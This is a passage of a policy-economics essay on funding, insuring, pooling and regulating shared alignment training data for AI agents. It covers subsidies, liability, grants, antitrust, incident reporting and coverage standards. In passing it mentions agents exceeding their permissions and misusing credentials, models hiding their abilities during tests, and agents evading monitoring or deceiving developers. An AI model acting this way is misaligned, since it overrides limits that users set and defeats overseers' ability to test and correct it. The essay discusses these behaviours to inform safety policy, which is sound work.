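Now suppose that courts make each developer pay for the harm its own agents do to outsiders, which is a fifth of the total. Each developer's stake rises from 100/(1 + G) to 500/(1 + G), and the pool grows to 21.4 units. It stops there because a unit bought by one developer also reduces what the other four owe in damages, and the buyer gets none of that saving. (The developers would also buy 21.4 units if they acted as a group without liability, but the match is a coincidence of the numbers.)

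| Policy | Units bought | Public spending | Total cost of coverage and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 259 |
| 50% subsidy | 13.1 | 6.6 | 190 |
| 96% subsidy | 49 | 47 | 99 |
| Full liability | 21.4 | 0 | 133 |
| Full liability and 80% subsidy | 49 | 39.2 | 99 |

Without a subsidy, courts could reach 49 units only by charging each developer six times the harm its agents did. Outsiders would then suffer harm worth 40 and receive 240. Ordinary compensation only covers the harm done, and a developer facing such bills might leave the market.

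### Ways to spend public money

A grant pays a team to try something. It suits work whose result nobody can specify in advance, such as finding out which situations agents handle badly. If the team finds nothing useful, the funder loses its money.

With a prize, the funder pays only for success, so it needs a measure of success that competitors can't game. It might offer $5 million for the scenarios that most reduce credential misuse on a hidden test, provided the winner publishes them. The losing teams bear their own costs, and several may have written nearly the same scenarios.

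With a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy anything that meets a specification at a fixed price. It might offer $1,000 for each of the first 10,000 working environments in which an agent can finish its task only by exceeding its permissions. The government pays nothing if nobody delivers, but it has to describe what it wants beforehand, which is hard for failures nobody has seen.

A public body can also build the data itself. The UK's AI Security Institute already sees AI agents misbehave in its own tests. It could turn these cases into open training environments, but it would then need other cases for testing, because developers would train on the published ones.

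### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from February 2026, puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several governments and charities also support the fund. More than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants, which averaged about £450,000.

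The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range, and all three are about methods. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system that tracks how trustworthy its sources are. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. A group of economists is studying which rules and rewards would lead an AI system to behave well when nobody knows its goals.

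*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyzes an agent that may hide its abilities during a test to influence what it is allowed to do afterward. If more capable models are also better aligned, the tester can do as well as if it knew everything about the agent. If more capable models are worse aligned, asking the agent to reveal itself achieves nothing, and the tester should give every model the same permissions. These published results are a public good because any developer can use them, but they add nothing to anyone's training data.

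The fund's terms leave open whether other developers could use any data it paid for. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients own what they create, but the fund gets a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others, so it could license a dataset to every developer. The funders decide on publication limits case by case, and projects with venture capital may face stricter ones. An older OpenAI grant program expected recipients to make their results public.

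In February, the AI Security Institute planned to open another round of applications in the summer. By August, its page for *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. Datasets and environments need maintenance as agents and software change, and a single round of grants lasting up to two years doesn't pay for much of it.

Other programs fund similar work. The AI Security Institute gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public systems, according to its announcement, *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The teams listed on the *Funded projects* page of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency work on subjects such as category theory and formal verification.

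In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The announcement doesn't earmark any of the money for training data, but the institute could spend some of it turning its test results into data that developers can use.

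### Does public money replace private money?

Suppose five developers want a pool of 9 units in total. If the government puts in 5, they will buy only the other 4. The pool is no larger than before, and taxpayers have paid for more than half of it. Economists call this crowding out.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed when public funding crowds out private contributions in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). If the government taxes only people who already contribute, and takes no more from anyone than that person was giving, they cut their contributions by exactly the amount of the tax. If some of the money comes from people who weren't contributing, the total rises. The contributors are in effect richer, because someone else has paid for part of what they wanted, and they spend some of the gain on the public good. The five-developer example leaves out this wealth effect, so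 crowding out is complete until the government has bought 9 units and the developers have nothing left to cut.

The government would therefore get more data by subsidizing developers' purchases than by buying data itself, especially when the budget is small. As a subsidy, the same 5 units of public money would cover about 41% of the price, and the developers would buy 12.1 units of data. The advantage nearly disappears at 49 units of data, for which the government would spend 47 through the subsidy and 49 if it bought everything itself.

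Crowding out also depends on what the public money buys. A public dataset of everyday failures, such as deleting customers' files, would probably replace some of the developers' own work. Public spending on data about rare disasters that mostly hurt outsiders would replace little, because developers spend little on it themselves.

Nobody appears to have measured crowding out in alignment research, but officials try to prevent it by choosing projects carefully. On its *Grants* page, the AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, for research that "would not otherwise occur". That condition rules out paying a university for work it would have done anyway, but a developer might still stop doing similar work once the university's results are public.

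OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project may show that public money attracts private money, or OpenAI may have moved the money from its own research. OpenAI said it wanted to support ideas pursued outside the leading developers, which are better placed to do work that needs their models and a lot of computing power. This division of labor makes it less likely that the grant replaced OpenAI's own research. It does less to fill gaps in the shared data, because many of the missing situations appear only in the developers' own logs.

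### Where liability loses its force

The figure of 21.4 units in the example is based on the assumptions that courts trace all harm to the responsible developer, that the developer can pay, and that it pays at once. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when each assumption fails.

| Problem | Share of outsiders' harm that affects developers' decisions | Units bought |
|---|---|---|
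| None | 100% | 21.4 |
| Courts can trace only half the harm | 50% | 16.3 |
| Damages come ten years later, discounted at 10% a year | 39% | 14.9 |
| Developers can pay only a tenth of the damages | 10% | 10.8 |
| All three | 2% | 9.4 |

With all three problems, liability adds less than half a unit to the 9 that developers would buy anyway. Harm caused by agents is particularly difficult to trace. When an agent deletes a database, the cause might be the model, the scaffolding around it, or the customer who gave the agent too much access. Each company can blame the others, and the evidence may be in logs that only one of them holds.

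Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from environmental damage that such companies take less care. But precautions are in a sense cheaper for a company with few assets, because if an accident bankrupted it, it would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. Trout points out that this matters little when the accident is very unlikely.

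Large developers could pay court-ordered damages for most accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, describes a catastrophe that does about $100 billion in direct damage and erases several trillion dollars of economic output. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover the direct damage, but would fall far short if a court also ordered the company to pay for the lost output. A smaller developer could not cover even the direct damage.

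Liability can also make developers more secretive. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose its engineers circulate a report on 50 cases in which an agent used someone else's login. If the agent later uses an outsider's login, the report helps to prove that the developer knew about the danger. The developer's lawyers may prefer that nobody write the report, and they will surely object to sharing it with competitors. A rule meant to encourage better coverage in alignment data then reduces the supply of incident records needed to build it.

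A no-fault rule, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, removes part of this problem. A record of what the developer knew no longer affects whether it has to pay, although it may still want to hide evidence that its agent caused the harm. Trout favors no-fault liability because it leaves companies less room to argue their way out of paying. But a developer would owe damages even if it had taken every sensible precaution.

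### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall under some conditions. It creates moral hazard, meaning that a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. But insurers can also reduce risk by charging careful customers less, inspecting them, setting safety rules, refusing to cover the worst risks, and paying for research. These efforts can outweigh the moral hazard only if something was already keeping companies from taking enough care.

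The standard example is a developer with limited assets. Suppose it is worth $50 billion and its agents have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. It could buy data that would halve that chance for $100 million a year. This would prevent $250 million a year in expected damage, so the data are worth buying for society. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so the data would reduce its own expected losses by only $25 million a year, and it won't buy them.

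If the law requires full insurance and the insurer charges exactly the expected damage, the premium is $500 million a year. Buying the data would cut the premium to $250 million, so the developer would gain by doing so. This works only if the insurer notices the improvement. If it charges the same premium regardless, the developer saves nothing by buying the data and loses even its original $25 million incentive to do so.

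However, insurers are far from able to cover such a disaster in full. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think coverage for a business that uses agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, if insurers work together. A $5 billion policy for the developer in this example would cost about $5 million a year, and the data would save it $2.5 million in premiums, far too little to change its decision. With a policy of that size, the insurer would have to influence the developer mainly through the conditions it set. If the developer couldn't legally release a model without insurance, an insurer could refuse coverage until the developer filled a particular gap in its data.

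The law would have to require developers to buy insurance, because a company gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. Trout cites a study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The study is useful evidence about companies with limited assets, but drillers' insurers had a long record of spills and leaks to work from, which AI insurers would lack.

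### Why a mutual might pay for shared data

Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to buy coverage for catastrophes from a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurance company owned by its customers). Ordinary insurers would still cover routine accidents. Developers would not be allowed to insure themselves through a subsidiary that covered nobody else, since the risk would then stay inside the company.

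In the five-developer example, five separate insurers would have the same problem as the developers, because a unit of shared coverage bought by one would also reduce the claims the other four had to pay. A mutual pays everyone's claims, so it keeps the whole saving. If it covered all the harm to developers and outsiders, it would buy 49 units, the best amount, without a subsidy. If courts could trace only half the harm to outsiders, it would still buy 37.7, compared with 16.3 for developers acting separately. Without liability, the mutual would just be joint purchasing by the developers and would stop at 21.4.

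Car insurers set a precedent by founding a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout notes that it is easier for three insurers with 80% of the market to cooperate than for hundreds of millions of drivers. That point applies better to the many businesses that use agents than to the leading developers, who are already few and still don't pool their alignment data. A mutual would therefore have to succeed because it pays the claims, not because it brings together a scattered industry.

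The developers insured by a mutual would also own it, so they might set premiums too low or vote against research that would help the member furthest behind. Trout considers the objections that insurers could become a lobby and that insurance would replace direct regulation. A legislature might feel less pressure to set safety rules once every developer was insured. But insurance can't fully replace those rules, because insurers can't cover deliberate misuse by their customers, and a payout would be useless after a disaster that left no one alive to receive it.

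Pricing is probably the hardest practical problem. Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect that method to fail for AI agents because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. They propose using performance tests instead, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Insurers would then have a direct interest in how well the tests cover dangerous situations, since a test that misses some would make the premium too low. But developers would also have a new reason to train on near-copies of the tests, which can make the scores misleading.

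A government could promise to pay for losses too large for any insurer, an option that Trout, Koyejo and colleagues include for catastrophes. But a developer that expects the government to pay for the worst accidents has less reason to invest in preventing them, unless it pays a fee that rises with the risk.

### Why insurers don't pool their losses

Insurers should eventually know a lot about what goes wrong with AI agents, because customers have to describe their losses to make a claim. Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine these records in a shared database, like one that already exists for cyberattacks. They describe some of the infrastructure that insurers need as a public good, and an incident database fits that description. Each insurer would benefit from the others' records but would bear the cost and risk of sharing its own.

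Much of the information currently isn't in a form that insurers could share. Most coverage of agents is "silent", meaning it comes from older policies for hacking, professional mistakes or general liability that don't mention AI. An insurer may pay for a deleted database without recording that an agent deleted it. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend a standard way of classifying incidents and want insurers to require a technical report before settling a large claim. Several parts of this system are of little use until the others exist, so no single insurer has much reason to start.

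Competition discourages sharing too, because an insurer with better records can set better prices than its rivals. Trout and colleagues expect this advantage to be short-lived, since agents change so quickly that past losses soon stop predicting new ones. This is a good argument for sharing, but it also means the shared records would lose value for pricing. They might stay useful for longer as training data, because some lessons, such as not using a colleague's login, still apply when an agent can work for a month instead of a day.

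The best precedent may be the Closed Claims Project, which pooled records of medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths while insurance became easier to get. Waiting until a claim closes presumably makes sharing safer, because nobody can use the record to win the case. But a lawsuit can last years, and developers would want to know about a new kind of failure before training their next model.

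Ordinary insurance might also exclude the losses that matter most. More than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so one gap in a developer's training data could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now, because they are too large and too closely linked to insure. An insurer that follows this advice has a reason to check how a customer uses an agent, but not to improve the underlying model.

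People from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the plan, but many of its authors work in the insurance industry, which would profit from a larger market for AI coverage.

### Who decides which data to buy

A subsidy or mutual can correct the amount of spending and still pay for the wrong data. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and a capable team. It doesn't list coverage, and the institute also asks for ideas that "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". That rule is sensible for research but works poorly when the goal is coverage. If one team had already written 500 scenarios about logins, another team's proposal to write 500 about backups would count as an incremental improvement.

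Each funder in the project may also score proposals by its own criteria, and some of the funders are developers. Developers know best which situations their agents handle badly, so excluding them would waste information. But a developer might steer money toward gaps in its own data, or away from subjects that would embarrass it. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in Parliament, raised a related concern in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA helps fund the Alignment Project, and its chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to keep his public post. Onwurah called this a conflict of interest and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. She did not claim in the letter that the appointment had affected any grant.

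Even an impartial funder can end up paying for quantity rather than useful scenarios. Suppose it pays $960 toward every scenario, assuming each costs $1,000 to build. A seller might use a language model to produce a near-copy of an existing scenario for $10 and keep $950, though agents would learn nothing from the copy. In the five-developer example, if half of the 49 subsidized units were duplicates, the total cost would be 147 instead of 99. Liability alone would bring the total to 133 without any public spending.

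Some funders already check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The AI developer Thinking Machines, through its *Safety Research Grants* program, judges proposals for new tests partly on how well their scores capture the ability in question. A fund for coverage could apply the same idea by paying a large bounty to the first team that documents a new situation in which a current agent does harm. It could pay less for variations, and only if agents trained on the original still failed them.

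This would direct more of the money to finding situations and less to producing text. The funder would also have to judge when two situations are the same. For example, an agent might or might not learn the same lesson from a stray login to a payroll system as from a stray login to a code repository. To find out, the funder would have to train an agent on one and test it on the other.

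## What could sharing agreements, disclosure rules and standards do?

Developers could also pay for shared coverage together, without an insurer. The five developers in the example would buy 21.4 units as a group. They would buy the best amount, 49 units, only if they also had to pay for the harm to outsiders.

A consortium also has to keep its members. With all five developers inside, each pays 4.3 for coverage and bears harm of 4.5, a total of 8.7. If one leaves, the other four still buy 19 units. If the pool is open to everyone, the developer that left pays nothing and bears harm of 5, so every member has an incentive to leave. If the consortium shuts that developer out, the developer has to buy 9 units of its own and its total cost rises to 19. A lasting consortium would therefore probably have to make its coverage a club good, available only to members. But the excluded developer's agents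 would then do twice as much harm to outsiders as they would with access to the pool.

Competition between members can also reduce how much data the group buys. In the earlier example with rivalry, a developer loses 64% of its gain from safer agents. If that money goes to other members, the group as a whole loses nothing and still buys 21.4 units, but if it goes to customers through lower prices, the group buys only 12.4.

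| Arrangement | Units bought | Total cost of coverage and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers acting alone | 9 | 259 |
| Consortium of five, with 64% of the gains going to customers | 12.4 | 199 |
| Consortium of three, with the pool open to all five | 16.3 | 161 |
| Consortium of five | 21.4 | 133 |
| Consortium of five that also pays for outsiders' harm | 49 | 99 |

### What antitrust law allows

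In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without weighing any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

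Felstead expects that developers could test each other's models, exchange incident reports and build models for safety research together without serious trouble. Agreements that affect how the companies compete are risky, such as setting a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety work, or one developer leaving business customers to another. Sharing release dates or pricing plans is also dangerous, even without a formal agreement.

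By this reasoning, most ways of sharing alignment data look fairly safe. A developer that publishes its credential scenarios on its own initiative has made no agreement, so Section 1 shouldn't apply. Joint purchases of scenarios would probably come under the rule of reason. So would a division of labor in which one developer covers stray logins and another covers backups, as long as it doesn't turn into an understanding about who sells to whom. Incident records need more care, because they can identify customers or reveal unreleased products.

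An agreement among developers not to release any model until its data cover certain situations raises antitrust concerns because it resembles a restriction on output. Felstead analyzes four versions of a similar scheme, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, but developers that contract to pause together run a considerable risk. If an independent auditor's findings trigger the pause, the developers have a somewhat better case for being judged under the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, they don't violate antitrust law by obeying it. Governments are therefore better placed than a consortium to require coverage before release.

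Developers that want more certainty have a few options, all with drawbacks. One is to notify the government of a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts then apply the rule of reason, and a company that loses a lawsuit can limit the damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that this generally requires a formal contract, which doesn't suit researchers who need to warn each other quickly. That matters less for a data consortium, whose members would need a contract anyway to divide the costs.

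A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't plan to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. The process often takes months, and a favorable letter doesn't bind the department later or stop private lawsuits.

Companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for a safe harbor for AI safety and security work, and the Mercatus Center asked the agencies to judge joint safety testing and standards under the rule of reason. The investment firm Andreessen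 Horowitz, in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), argued that the uncertainty is hardest on start-ups, which can't afford a legal analysis of every project.

Restoring the old guidelines wouldn't help the leading developers much. The guidelines presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the partners held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. Felstead doubts that frontier developers would qualify.

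It is hard to tell how much of the secrecy around safety data comes from antitrust law. The Just Security article calls it a central factor, citing testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that its members hadn't discussed how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Its authors had also drafted an earlier version of the exemption they recommend. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law leaves more room than the debate suggests. Legal caution may well slow private conversations between researchers, but it can't explain why a developer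 doesn't publish scenarios it has invented.

### The proposed exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would create two exemptions. One would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about six kinds of AI security risk, and "assistance" explicitly includes data. The other would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. In either case, a company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk.

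The exemption would cover some alignment data. One of the six risks is AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including through unauthorized or deceptive activity. Scenarios where agents secretly coordinate to evade monitoring should qualify. A scenario where an agent deletes a customer's files probably wouldn't, unless the files helped run critical infrastructure. The exemption would mostly cover rare and dangerous failures, which developers have the least commercial reason to work on.

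The bill's "exclusive purpose" requirement could make sharing training data legally risky. Only an insubstantial part of the activity may serve other purposes, and a company that receives data must have controls to limit other uses of it. But training on a scenario changes the model that the developer sells. If the data also made the agent more useful, a plaintiff could argue that the exchange had a commercial purpose. Shared tests would fit the bill's wording better. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a developer may train its commercial models on shared safety data.

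The political argument has been mostly about the second exemption. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for permission to coordinate it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

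Antitrust specialists are also wary. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

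These objections have much less force against shared data, because pooled scenarios give customers more reliable agents, while a coordinated delay gives them less, at least for a while. The bill covers data sharing and coordinated delays in separate paragraphs, so Congress could pass one without the other. In September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defense bill, although the chance of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year looked slim.

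Even a perfect exemption would only permit sharing. A developer that expects to free ride, or that fears helping a rival, would have no more reason to contribute than before.

### Do incident reports reach other developers?

Disclosure rules can make developers share information they would rather keep private. The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act states the duty in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details for companies that sign it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

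| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Broadly the same as California |
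| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What other developers can expect to see | No routine access to reports | An anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 | An annual report from the office |

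The reporting thresholds leave out most of the incidents that would improve the coverage of alignment data. When Claude Opus 4.6 used another person's GitHub token, nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so the developer probably wouldn't have had to report it under any of these rules. An agent that erased a company's database might count as causing serious property damage under the European rules, but California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. Near misses are more common than disasters and often involve the same mistake, so they are an easier source of training data.

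Officials do not share the reports they do receive. California exempts them from its public-records law, and this protects trade secrets and makes companies more willing to be frank. But another developer cannot train on an annual summary that counts the models that evaded monitoring. The developer would need to know what task the agent had, which tools and permissions it could use, what it did, and how people noticed. An agency could extract those facts from each report, replace the names and pay a contractor to build an environment around them, though none of the three sets of rules requires this.

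Aviation offers a better model, and Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation on safety. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, removed the names and published the lessons for the whole industry. Regulators waive some penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. A similar protection for AI developers would reduce their fear that incident records will later help someone sue them.

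Without such protection, a duty to report can discourage developers from looking for incidents. For example, suppose a developer could search another million sessions for $1 million and would find 20 incidents, each worth $80,000 to it as training data. It would gain $600,000 after the cost of the search. But if each report cost $40,000 in legal fees and bad publicity, the developer would lose $200,000 by searching. A reporting rule therefore also needs a minimum standard for monitoring.

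Pooled reports would also help a regulator estimate how many kinds of failure nobody has found. It could use the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which is to mark one catch and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. Say one developer has found 40 kinds of failure and another has found 30, with 12 on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together the developers have found 58, so about 42 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both developers are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones. A regulator can make this estimate only if it sees both lists and they describe failures in the same terms.

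### The White House accord and federal testing

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Executives from six companies also signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

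1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the other layers.

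The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Amodei described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but Mascellino mentions no duty to share data, tests or incident records. The first layer comes closest to requiring coverage, since a developer can hardly keep its agents out of other people's systems without training or testing them in situations where they could get in. But each company decides which situations to include. An auditor could confirm that every control works as designed even if the company has no control for a stray login.

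The third layer might still spread some knowledge. An auditor that worked for several developers would notice when two of them had the same gap, and could suggest a test to a third without revealing where the idea came from. Confidentiality terms would have to allow this, and the signatories could agree on such terms at their regular meetings.

The federal government also examines models itself. Just Security describes an executive order that calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before a developer releases a new frontier model. The government has kept its testing framework private, and Nolan reported that smaller developers are unhappy about this. Their complaint seems fair, because a large company that talks to officials every week can probably work out what they are looking for, while a start-up may find out only when its model fails.

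The government has a good reason to keep individual test items secret, since developers could train on them, but much less reason to hide the kinds of situations it tests. If it announced that it tests how agents behave when they find someone else's credentials, every developer would know to cover that case, and the exact scenarios could stay secret.

### What a coverage standard could require

A standard could start from a list of circumstances that determine whether an action does harm. For an agent that finds a way into a system, four of them might be:

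- **Owner:** the access belongs to the user, a colleague or a stranger.
- **Reversibility:** the agent's action is fully, partly or not at all reversible.
- **Instructions:** they permit the action, forbid it or don't mention it.
- **Pressure:** the agent has an easy alternative, a slow one or none.

Four circumstances with three possible values each give 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values, such as a stranger's login together with instructions that don't cover the situation, so a developer doesn't need a scenario for each combination. But some failures may occur only when three circumstances combine. The nine scenarios include only a third of the possible combinations of three, while a set of 27 can include them all. A standard could require every pair for ordinary agents and every combination of three for agents that work with payrolls or power grids.

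The second requirement would be a test on variants the developer hasn't seen. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate in that situation is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a mistake, or about 243,000 for all 81 combinations. Anthropic's 100,000 queries about Opus 4.6 started from around 750 scenarios, or roughly 133 queries each. Even with no failures, 133 independent trials would rule out only rates above about 2.2%.

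A standard could also set a minimum effective sample size, which measures how many logged runs are informative about the current model. The minimum would have to apply separately to each listed situation, because otherwise a developer could meet it with thousands of ordinary coding sessions and none involving someone else's login.

Each requirement invites its own form of gaming:

| Requirement | How a developer could game it | Possible remedy |
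|---|---|---|
| A list of situations | Cover each item as cheaply as possible and ignore everything else | Test some situations that aren't on the list, and add new ones from incident reports |
| Tests on unseen variants | Train on near-copies of past tests | Change the structure of the scenarios as well as the names and details |
| A minimum effective sample size | Fill the log with near-duplicates, which the formula counts as separate runs | Count groups of similar runs once |

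The first remedy is probably the most important. Developers will put their effort into whatever the list contains, so a fixed list could leave agents less safe in situations it omits than a vaguer rule would. A standard should also test the finished agent, including its scaffolding, because in Tsoy's model a minimum that applies only to the provider may lead its business customers to collect less data.

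How much a testing standard achieves depends partly on who runs the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework built around a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before each release. Under that framework, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's staff and tools would therefore limit what the rule could achieve. A 30-day deadline might be enough for a few thousand automated runs, but not for building new environments after the first results.

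The framework assumes that private assessors would do much of the assessment. The institute points out that with only about five developers at the frontier, a government team could be faster and more independent. Private assessors would have an incentive to be lenient if developers could choose and pay them. But a single government team could miss the same things every time. As one compromise, CAISI could write and guard the hidden scenarios, and licensed companies could run them. CAISI would assign the assessor so that the developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

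### The costs of sharing

Whether a common pool gives every developer's agents the same blind spots depends on how developers use it. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of missing a situation, independently of the others. With separate data, one agent in five fails on average, and the chance that all five fail is about 0.03%. If all five replace their own work with a single common dataset of the same quality, the average stays the same but the chance that all of them fail rises to 20%. If they instead combine their five datasets, the agents fail only when all five developers missed the situation, so the average failure rate and the chance that all five fail are both about 0.03%. Pooling is dangerous mainly when it leads developers to stop looking for such situations themselves. A consortium could guard against this by requiring each member to contribute some situations that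 aren't already in the pool.

Tests are less likely to leak if an outside tester holds them. Each year, the tester could also retire a fifth of its scenarios, release them for training, and replace them with new ones. Developers would get a steady supply of realistic material, and no scenario would have to stay secret for more than five years.

Attackers can also learn from shared scenarios. Cases in which agents misuse credentials, for example, show how to tempt an agent into misusing them. Sharing most everyday failures would tell attackers little new, since users already describe them on public forums. Records of real break-ins are more sensitive, but a consortium could replace working exploits with harmless imitations, since an agent doesn't need a real vulnerability to learn to leave the system alone. Where no imitation works, members could share the record only after the affected company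 has repaired the flaw, or give it only to a government tester.

Privacy is the strongest reason not to exchange raw logs. Removing names isn't always enough, because an unusual project can identify the company behind it. Rebuilding the situation with invented people and files avoids most of the problem, although Lim and Neo's comparison suggests the result would be less realistic. Developers could make the invented scenarios more realistic by modeling them on real sessions from a few customers who give permission, perhaps for a fee.

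Barriers to entry are harder to dismiss, because excluding non-members holds a consortium together but also keeps newcomers out. The Frontier Model Forum had no start-ups among its members when Just Security described it, and even SpaceXAI didn't belong. A costly standard could have the same effect. If compliance costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 40%.

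A consortium can avoid much of this by charging according to size. In the five-developer example, an additional small developer with a twentieth of the others' stake in its own agents' mistakes would buy only 1.2 units of coverage on its own. Free access to the consortium's 21.4 units would cost the other members nothing and would cut the harm its agents do by 90%. The large members would lose little by exempting it from payment, since it would never have contributed much, and ending the exemption at a fixed size would make it harder for them to leave. Regulators could make open access on these terms a condition of any antitrust protection, which would also partly answer Ferguson's objection.
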